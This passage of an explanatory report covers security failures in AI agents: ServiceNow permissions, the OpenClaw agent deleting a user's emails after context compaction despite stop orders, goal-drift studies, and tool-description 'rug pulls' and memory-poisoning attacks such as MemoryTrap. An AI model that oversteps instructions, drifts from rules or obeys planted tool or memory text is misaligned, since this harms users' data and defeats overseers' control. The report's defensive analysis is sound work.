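A revised prompt allowed the models to block an email despite a match if something else looked wrong. This worked fairly well for GPT-4o-mini, which now blocked 77% of the matched phishing emails and 8% of legitimate mail. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 96% of the matched phishing emails but also 68% of legitimate mail.

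These figures are poor estimates of error rates in a real office, because most real email is legitimate and a working email system can also use the sender's authentication record and past correspondence. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, because each model received the same emails with every prompt.

### A permission and a request

The ServiceNow and email cases involve permissions and system prompts, which administrators often set up together. Software enforces permissions. With role masking, the platform compares two lists of roles and refuses any action that needs a role missing from either, whatever the model has read. An instruction in a system prompt, such as "never share restricted tickets", is a request that the model may not follow, however firmly it is phrased. Its effect depends on the model, the exact wording and the other text in the context window.

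The difference also matters when a supplier changes the model. ServiceNow moved its default outside models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in 2026, according to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes*. A list of approved roles works the same way before and after such a change, but Litvak's results with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku suggest that a prompt may not, so customers need to test their prompts again with each new model.

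Permissions work only if every tool enforces them. ServiceNow warns that one common way of writing a tool bypasses the access rules on its data tables, while a secure variant of the same code applies them. Permissions also leave some decisions to the model, because a role cannot separate a useful ticket edit from one that leaks a secret, or an honest email from a phishing one.

A good prompt helps with that judgement. Litvak recommends adding facts the email cannot supply, such as the age of the sender's domain or whether it appears on a list of known threats. A company can also limit what happens when the judgement is wrong. If an email agent can flag a link but has no tool to open it, a person still makes the decision after a mistaken "yes". Any rule that would cause serious harm if broken should be set as a permission wherever software can express it.

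### Who answers for a default

ServiceNow's reply to Costello implies that customers are responsible for documented settings. There is a reasonable case for this, since customers are paying partly for agents that can share work, and ServiceNow cannot know which agents in a particular company should cooperate. The customer decides who may use an agent, which tools it has and which of those tools need approval. Tighter defaults can also break things people rely on. For example, ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that an overly restrictive role list may block access an agent was supposed to have.

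The argument works well for the property that cancels supervised execution, which is off by default, so a customer harmed by it must have turned it on. It works less well for discovery, because customers had to find the risk before they could remove it. According to AppOmni, the platform often grouped agents into teams without users realising, and ServiceNow clarified its documentation only after Costello's report. Customers who set up their agents before then did so without the clearer version.

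The main argument for secure defaults, meaning settings that are safe until someone deliberately loosens them, is that overly strict settings are easier to notice than overly loose ones. When a default is too strict, an agent fails at a task, somebody complains and an administrator grants the missing access. Everything appears to work under a loose default, so an attacker may be the first to notice the mistake. The supplier can also see more easily how several individually harmless settings combine, because it designed them all and can test them together once for every customer.

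ServiceNow has made it harder to assume that a customer chose to have an agent. *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* explains that the company now switches on some of its AI features automatically, many of them from 20 January 2026. One is a workflow named "Manage alerts autonomously". For existing customers, an upgrade can activate a feature that they had installed but never turned on, provided no administrator has changed its roles. Boswell, another ServiceNow employee, assures security customers that AI features are "not active by default". Both statements may be true if Boswell means that nothing starts until a customer installs a Now Assist product, but an administrator who read only Boswell's statement could wrongly assume that installed features stay off until someone turns them on.

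ServiceNow has also tightened its settings, which suggests that it sees some merit in the argument. Besides requiring role masking, it now prevents users from invoking an agent unless an administrator allows it, whereas earlier releases allowed this by default. The new invocation rule would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator in the test was authorised to invoke both agents. The rule also applies only to newly activated systems, so long-standing customers may still have to find and tighten the old settings themselves.

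## Drift during a long task: the OpenClaw email deletion and goal-drift experiments

The models in Litvak's email test received their instructions again with every message, but an agent on a long task can lose an instruction when the software that runs it shortens the conversation. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app.

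### The inbox deletion

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, OpenClaw had handled a test inbox well for weeks before Yue tried it on her real one. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent program replaces a long conversation with a summary. According to Yue's posts, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the instruction was lost at that point.

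Yue's screenshot shows four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, beginning with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with an order, in capital letters, to stop. The agent went on deleting, and one of its commands included a comment to keep going until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts it in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. These accounts all draw on what Yue posted.

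Yue herself also made the diagnosis that compaction caused the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She might have missed one, and had not worked that part out. The screenshot shows the deletions but not the summary that replaced the conversation, so compaction is a likely but unproven explanation.

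### How a summary can lose a rule

Most agent programs compact long conversations, as Codex does. They measure length in tokens, which here means word fragments and has nothing to do with access tokens. The process usually has four steps:

1. The program counts the tokens in the conversation after each turn.
2. When the count nears a limit, often 90% to 95% of the context window, the program asks a model to summarise the work so far.
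3. The program discards the old conversation and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The model carries on from the summary. It cannot look up the original wording unless the program saved a copy.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find duplicates among 400 supplier invoices and tells it not to contact any supplier until she has checked the list. After 310 invoices, the context window is nearly full, so the agent condenses its history into a summary: "Task: resolve duplicate invoices. Checked 310 of 400 and found 12 duplicates. Next: check the remaining 90, then settle the duplicates with suppliers." The summary records progress accurately enough for the agent to continue smoothly, but it omits the restriction and turns a request to find duplicates into a plan to contact suppliers.

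*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. The agent in the example needs the restriction only to finish the invoices the way the manager wanted, and can finish them without it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the inbox case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, but was told not to act until instructed. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted message telling it to continue, which did not approve any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule.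 The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in only two of them.

The researchers then repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A missing rule therefore explains much of the damage but not all. A summary can also change the task, as in one session where it turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent may then follow the new task description instead of the repeated rule.

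Estimates of how often rules disappear vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, only 17% of restrictions survived on average. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 user instructions in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction. Wang and colleagues' tests were much harsher, since they usually gave the rule once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and mostly used smaller models to write the summaries. In the real sessions, summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

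Repeated compaction makes the losses worse, because the model writes each new summary from the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating on a software-building task. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The agents that cheated in these runs had started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not cause it.

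Whether a missing rule leads to a forbidden action depends on the rule. In *Governance Decay* (2026), Chen, of the Beijing Institute of Technology, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of trials. Most of these violations involved company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for those rules, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often respect without being told. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so compaction that keeps more text should lead to fewer violations.

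The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that switches to a cheaper summarising model could therefore make an agent more likely to break rules without changing the agent's own model.

### Measuring goal drift

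An agent can also move away from an instruction that is still in its context window. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and measures it in a simulated investment fund. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on newer models, and *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) moves it to software development.

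| | Arike and colleagues | Menon and colleagues | Saebo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Invest for profit or for low emissions, as instructed | The same fund, plus ordering patients in an emergency room | Write code under a rule that favours one value over another |
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini and five newer models, two of them with and without extended reasoning | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 |
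| Length | 30 steps under pressure, or up to 64 steps on a temporary goal and then 10 on the main one | 30 steps for the fund and 45 for the emergency room, with shorter tests after a change of goal or model | 12 coding requests |
| Pressure | News stories and emails in favour of the other goal | Similar messages, and patient deaths in the emergency room | Comments in the code |
| Measure of drift | Shortfall in correct investment compared with a baseline run | Share of money in the wrong stocks, or of patients in the wrong order | Share of runs that break the rule at each step |

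Arike and colleagues first ran each agent without pressure to get a baseline for how it invested. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest possible drift. The researchers also measured drift through inaction, in which an agent keeps stocks that its goal requires it to sell.

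Agents with a plain instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when messages urged them to consider emissions. With the goals reversed, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, almost eliminated the drift.

The forceful prompt worked less well when the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Agents generally drifted more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions, so a monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would miss some of the drift.

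Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, so length alone did not explain the results. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased as the examples accumulated. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

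The newer models in Menon and colleagues' study showed almost no drift under the original pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered from the same kind of handover in the emergency room scenario, possibly because the choice there was simpler. A model that resists drift in its own work may still continue another agent's mistake, which matters when companies pass long tasks between cheap and expensive models.

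Saebo and colleagues found the sharpest change within a single run. They told GPT-5 mini to write fast payment software that skipped a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. The model followed this instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. Most of the drift in this study was towards security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. Comments about data quality led it to export user records without removing personal details.

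All three studies measure departure from an instruction, which is not always harmful. The emergency-room agents were told to put insured patients first, so treating the sickest first counted as drift. None of the studies tested the models available at the end of 2026, and the simulated choices were unusually clear-cut. Still, the studies show that an agent can stop following a rule partway through a task even when the rule remains in its context window.

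### Agents that change themselves

The agents in these tests changed only during a run, but other agents learn from their own work and carry changes into later tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when this learning leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour, even without an attacker. They examined changes an agent can make to its underlying model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the parts of a task).

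In the model tests, systems trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and their safety scores fell afterwards. One agent trained to operate a computer had previously avoided phishing sites but lost that caution. The memory test involved no training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4% beforehand, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

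An agent can also learn the wrong goal from saved experience. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that begins to offer refunds nobody requested because its records link refunds with good ratings. Leading models made this kind of mistake more than 60% of the time across 40 constructed cases, choosing what had scored well before over what served the user or the business.

The study reports that agents created and reused potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These weaknesses are serious, but an agent might be just as bad at spotting a malicious tool when first deployed, so the comparisons before and after self-training and memory accumulation are better evidence of drift. The study also found safety problems after automatic changes to workflows.

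*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a later paper, supports the main finding and adds better controls. It tested agents on household tasks every 20 steps. Harmful requests succeeded more often soon after the agents began to reuse their memories, although every memory came from a harmless task. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

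Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues compared overall results and could not trace a particular failure to a particular update. They therefore paired each learning agent with a copy that could not learn, and tested both as personal assistants on the same tests. With Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the learning agents completed more tasks than the copies in all but one comparison, but they also had safety failures that the copies did not.

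The method searched for tests that the learning agent failed and its copy passed. Its results show that learning can cause such failures, but the failure rates are weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use. A company might keep an agent that is becoming less safe because the gain in completed tasks is easier to see than the loss of safety.

### What it takes to show drift

A single bad action does not show drift. The agent may always have made that mistake about once in every hundred runs, or its instructions may have been faulty from the start. To identify drift, an investigator has to compare how often the agent makes the mistake now with how often it did when someone approved the agent.

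| Failure | Rate at the start | Rate later | If the original conditions return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Low | Still low | Little change |
| Mistake present from the start | High | Still high | Little change |
| Drift | Low | Higher | The rate should fall, if the investigator has found the cause |

The baseline has to use the same task, tools and model settings, and it needs several runs because a model can respond differently to identical input. If an agent makes no mistakes in ten runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs without a mistake, the upper limit is about 3%.

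Yue's test inbox was a weak baseline because it was too small to show what happened after compaction. Wang and colleagues compared the same kind of agent on the same task before and after compaction. Cao and colleagues did not compare behavior over time, so the boundary crossings they counted, discussed earlier, may show a constant tendency to overreach rather than a change.

A second measure can help to separate drift from incompetence. In Saebo and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke one rule even without pressure, but a model that checked the records for deliberate violations did not find the same pattern. The agents may simply have become worse at applying the rule as the work grew longer. The damage to a company might be the same, but clearer instructions or shorter tasks would be a better remedy than a defence against persuasion.

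### When other controls depended on the missing rule

A lost instruction becomes part of a route for attack when someone was relying on it to make broad access safe. Yue's agent could delete mail, and the instruction to wait was supposed to stop it from doing so too soon. After compaction, the agent could still delete mail but no longer had the instruction. An outsider could then have tried to influence what it deleted by sending an email. No one has reported that this happened.

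In Chen's business example, a company tells its assistant never to email anyone outside the organisation, and the assistant correctly refuses to send a draft contract to an external lawyer. After a lot of other work and a compaction, someone makes the same request and the assistant sends the contract. Checks on the model, the credentials or the request would find nothing unusual, because none of them has changed. Chen points out that many systems for enforcing policy on agents assume the rule is still present when the agent decides. Outsiders can also make the rule more likely to be lost, because text in the material an agent reads can influence what the compaction summary leaves out.

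Drift can weaken controls outside the conversation too. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that was asked for a basic security check and ended up changing a firewall and restarting services until the system became inaccessible. Each step seemed reasonable given the one before. A firewall change made in the same way could also let an attacker in.

### Keeping restrictions outside the conversation

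The simplest defence is to save important rules separately and add them back after each compaction. OpenClaw has a file for this, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent edited it after the incident. When Chen's test program restored the exact rule after every compaction, violations fell from 30% to zero. The rule did not make the agents overly cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test.

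Saving the rules still requires identifying which ones are worth saving. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any restrictions into a separate list. The list captured more than 90% of them, and models then chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of test questions. This is a large improvement, but the remaining errors matter for an agent that deletes mail or sends payments, because it may act thousands of times. An agent can also still break a saved rule, as shown by the 13 sessions with deletions after Wang and colleagues repeated the rule.

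As with the ServiceNow agents, a rule against serious harm is therefore safer when enforced through the agent's permissions, which compaction cannot remove. Yue's assistant did not need the ability to delete mail until she had approved its list. Her experience also suggests that a person needs a switch that ends the program or withdraws its access, since a message in the chat may not stop the agent.

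Stored rules can also last too long. Wang and colleagues treat a restriction as valid until the user changes or withdraws it, or its scope ends. "Don't delete anything until I approve the list" should stop blocking those deletions once the user approves the list. If the saved copy stays in force, the agent will refuse legitimate work, and users may respond by turning the protection off.

If an agent's rules can be updated, an attacker can pretend to be the person entitled to change them. Chen tested messages that falsely announced a new policy from the operator, and agents broke the saved rule in 17% of trials. Adding a note that no message in the conversation could override the rule reduced this to 10%. A safer system accepts changes only through a separate settings page or another channel that an attacker cannot imitate in text the agent reads.

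### Tests, baselines and rollback

A regression test repeats old checks after a change to make sure that what worked before still works. An agent needs one after changes such as a new model, prompt, tool or summarising method. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that reconstructed incidents be rerun before each new release, alongside a version that lacks only the suspected cause. Comparing the two helps show whether a failure comes from the suspected cause or from some other part of the task.

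The tests have to be long enough to trigger compaction, preferably several times, and check the rules as well as the finished work. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with earlier and more frequent compaction, because the agents could recover what they needed from their files. A team that looked only at those scores would not have noticed the missing rules. Long tests are expensive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues spent about $800 on one set of 300 tests with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. Lowering the compaction limit can save money, but some tests still have to use the settings that customers will have.

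Between tests, a company can compare an agent's behaviour with a record of how it normally acts. If a mailbox agent that usually archives ten messages a day suddenly deletes 200, that should trigger an alarm and ideally a pause. Gradual change is harder to catch if the record keeps updating, because each weekly comparison might look normal even when the total decline since the original version is large. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss in safety compliance per generation adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The figure does not come from measuring real agents, but it shows why a company should keep at least one baseline fixed at the version that people approved.

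False alarms limit how sensitive such monitoring can be. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have 100 false alarms a day to examine. Das and colleagues report that monitoring the agents' written reasoning reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, but a company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own work. It could pause the agent immediately only for deletions, payments and changes of access, and review less serious differences in batches.

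Some alarms will flag real changes in behaviour that are harmless. An accounting agent behaves differently at the end of the financial year, and an email agent should delete more after its owner approves a clear-out. When a change is legitimate, somebody with authority should record the reason and approve a new baseline. The agent should not be able to do this itself, because it could then make its own drift the baseline.

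Rollback restores an earlier version of an agent after a test or alarm finds a problem. For an agent that learns, a company keeps dated copies of its memory, tools, instructions and model, and returns to the last copy that passes the safety tests. Waiting for the agent to recover is a poor alternative, because the household agents never returned to their original level of safety. But a full rollback also removes useful things the agent has learned, so a company may prefer to remove only the faulty memory and test the agent again.

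Restoring the agent does not undo what it has already done. A backup may recover deleted emails, but nobody can reliably retrieve a confidential contract the agent has sent to an outsider.

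## Memory and tools that change after they are trusted

Summer Yue lost her emails to drift that nobody planned. An attacker can cause such a change deliberately by offering an agent something harmless, waiting until the user trusts it, and then altering it. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 by altering a tool's description. In 2026, others showed that text planted once in a coding agent's memory could steer the agent for as long as the text stayed there.

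### A description that changed after approval

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025), a post by Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, describes an agent connected to two MCP servers. One server, which the user trusted, let the agent read and send WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

The fact tool had a harmless description when the user approved it at installation. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions for the model to use the WhatsApp tool to send the user's messages, along with the earlier chat history, to a number the researchers had chosen. The agent, running in Cursor, did so through the trusted tool and the user's own account, so WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection.

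The agent never had to call the fact tool. As in the Codex example, an agent program puts the descriptions of all available tools into the prompt, so text from one server can affect how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack relied on the model following text, not on the server's code.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message. But the dialog showed a bare phone number, which many people would not recognise as wrong, and the stolen history was outside the visible part of the message box. Some agent programs showed users the description at installation but did not report later changes to it.

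The post gives no success rate, and the attack could take only the chat history already loaded into the agent's context window. In a smaller theft, the researchers took the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions, though this took more adjustment. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, which would make control of the description more valuable to an attacker.

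### Why a single approval fails

A week earlier, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had called this kind of change a "rug pull" and compared it to a known problem with public collections of software packages, where a developer can publish a harmless package and add malicious code later. The user approves the tool as it is at the time, but if the agent program records that approval under the tool's name, it remains valid for whatever the name later refers to.

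*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), written for the security company Check Point, reported that Cursor stored some of its approvals in this way. Developers on the same project often share a configuration file that lists the project's MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Anyone able to edit the file could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless entry, then change its command but keep its name. Cursor then ran the new command each time the colleague opened the project, without asking again. The attack did not need to mislead a model, because Cursor ran the command itself.

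Check Point told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Check Point confirmed the fix with its own tests. Cursor did acknowledge the flaw in an advisory. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes the advisory and reports a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

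Check Point describes the new request as covering the configuration file. But a tool's description comes from the server, so it can change while the file stays the same. In its two posts, Invariant Labs mentions no fix for that problem by the makers of the affected programs.

### Approval by hash

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. An agent program can calculate the hash of a tool's description when the user approves it, and again before each call. If the hashes differ, the program blocks the call or asks the user to approve the new description.

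Wang and colleagues tested this in ROGUE-AI, their project for rebuilding reported incidents offline. Agents caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 when it depended on a hash of the tool's description, checked at each call. The researchers cite the Check Point case as their source, but their version changes the description, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration. In separate repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, the changed tool led to harm in 27 of 30 sessions.

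Sixteen sessions would normally be too few to show that a defence is reliable, but the small number matters less here because ordinary software compares the hashes. A changed description fails the comparison regardless of how the model would have reacted to it.

A matching hash shows that the description is the one the user approved, but not that it was safe to approve. Invariant Labs' first notice covers an addition tool whose description contained hidden instructions from the start. Cursor's agent followed them and handed over private files, including login keys. A hash check would have passed that tool every time. Somebody has to read the full description before the first approval, so Invariant Labs recommends that agent programs display all the text the model will see.

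A tool's description can also stay the same while the code behind it changes. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service, was copying every message to its developer. The first fifteen versions had done only what was advertised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, but the sixteenth added one line of code that did the copying. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads, which is a rough guide to the number of people affected.

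A hash of the tool's description would not have revealed that line, but a hash of the whole package would have. Invariant Labs advises users to pin the version of the server as well as its tools. Users can do this only if they have a copy of the code. When a supplier runs the server on its own machines, they can check the description but not the code.

Legitimate updates also change the hash, so a supplier who corrects a spelling mistake triggers the same approval request as an attacker who inserts an instruction. Showing the old and new text side by side would make each request quicker to judge.

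### MemoryTrap

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes about a user's preferences and projects in memory files that it reads in later sessions. In 2026, Cisco described how an attacker could take over these notes. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, where they had much the same authority as the model's standing instructions.

The attack began when a user gave the agent a routine job, setting up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the required packages, and the user agreed. One package included a script that ran during installation, an ordinary feature that attackers have long abused. The script overwrote the memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed the user's general settings to add the attacker's text to each new prompt and turn memory back on if the user had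 switched it off. These changes survived a restart and affected unrelated projects.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude Code obeyed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep the secret key for an online service. The agent recommended putting it in the project's shared source code, where anyone with access could read it, and gave no warning.

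Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it considers the computer's user fully trusted, including any script run under their account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A Cisco researcher calls removing the memories the right fix for this particular route in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for OWASP, a software-security organisation. The post uses the team's name for the attack, MemoryTrap.

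The change gives planted notes less authority, but it does not prevent a script from writing them. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for stopping there, since a malicious script with the user's rights could steal keys directly and would not need the agent's memory. But the memory still gives an attacker something extra, because a user who finds and deletes the bad package may not think to check the agent's notes, and insecure advice can end up in code that colleagues use.

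### How memory makes an intrusion last

Cisco's attack required code to run on the user's computer. Memory poisoning, the general term for planting false facts or instructions in an agent's memory, often requires only that the agent read a document. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

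Yang and colleagues added one such text to the result of a tool call and then followed the agent through later tasks, using five memory systems. With an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, the text affected at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the wording through repeated trials, the range was 30% to 71%. The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the agent switched between kinds of work. Under those conditions, it had no effect on later tasks with one of the systems, Letta.

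Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did that includes the instruction. In the first set of runs, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned memory retrieved one of these later copies, so deleting the original entry would not have been enough. Idan Habler of Cisco warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that poison can also reach other users and sub-agents that share the memory.

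Companies already attempt a mild form of memory poisoning for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember a business favourably, for instance as a trusted source. The companies hid them behind helpful-looking links, such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time.

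### Reviewing what goes into memory

According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), defences can intervene before an agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts on one. Intervening before storage would be the most convenient, since a memory the agent never stores needs no further attention.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the automatic review in Aegis, the author's own memory system. The review caught 83% of hidden instructions in one test, but refused none of 360 plain false statements. One of these was that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the correct number was 20. Although such statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi assumed that the attacker knew the questions in advance, which helped the false statements match them. A better filter would still have the same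 difficulty, because the statement about playlists is suspicious only to a reader who knows the right number.

Models have a similar weakness when they decide what to save. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, with false payment details and other planted notes among the documents they read. The five commercial models saved 34 of 290 notes with blunt wording, such as an order to ignore an earlier setting, but 132 of 250 with plain wording. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, saved all of them. GPT-6 Luna's caution also kept it from saving any of eight genuine payout accounts.

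### Recording where a memory came from

If a program records where each memory came from, it can restrict information from outsiders even when the text looks harmless. It has to record the origin when it first stores the memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that once an agent has summarised a web page in a note, the note may no longer show that it came from the page.

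Motwani compared an undefended memory with two uses of such records. In one, the model saw whether each memory was labelled as trusted, but could ignore the label. In the other, the program enforced the label, so that information from outside could not trigger a payment or data transfer until the user confirmed it. The table shows how many of the 150 planted items per model later caused a wrong action.

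| Model | No defence | Label shown | Label enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

A visible label was nearly enough for four of the models, but Llama almost always ignored it, so a company that changes models could lose the protection without noticing. Llama's remaining 5% under enforcement came from the simulated user, who approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%.

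Enforcement also reduces the share of requests that agents complete correctly without involving the user when nobody is attacking. That share fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each genuine fact from outside, and the program then treated the fact as the user's own statement. With the cautious models, labels without enforcement led to more questions than enforcement did, because the program merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and the models then asked again. Gemini completed only 70% of requests unaided in that condition.

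The planted notes were simple and did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better against both the undefended and the labelled memories. The simulated user also knew every correct answer, whereas a real user might look up a bank account in the same fraudulent email.

Using a memory's origin to rank it is riskier than using its origin to restrict actions. In Karunanidhi's system, a small penalty on outside information made no measurable difference, because the false statements resembled the questions so closely that they still ranked highly. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most outside information was harmless. But when the correct answers also came from outside, the penalty pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4%. Motwani's method avoids this problem because the agent can still read an outside fact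 and needs confirmation only to act on it.

### Expiry and a clean state

An expiry date limits how long a planted memory remains usable. In Motwani's test, outside information expired after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed it. Some genuine facts expired too, and the share of requests for which the agent lacked a needed detail rose by one to four percentage points. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) proposes gradually reducing trust in an entry as it ages, until the agent no longer uses it.

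Age is a weak sign of poisoning, since a user's oldest instruction may still be valid and the newest entry may be planted. Copying also obscures age, because a copy the agent made yesterday looks new even if the original is months old. Motwani's program therefore gives a merged entry the earliest expiry date of any of its parts.

A record of where each memory came from also helps remove poisoned memories after someone discovers them. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item, along with everything the agent had derived from it. This left no planted items in memory. Without the records, 67% to 93% of those that had been saved remained, because nothing connected the agent's notes to the documents. The test did not measure how many genuine memories the withdrawal also removed. There could be many, because the labels covered whole sessions.

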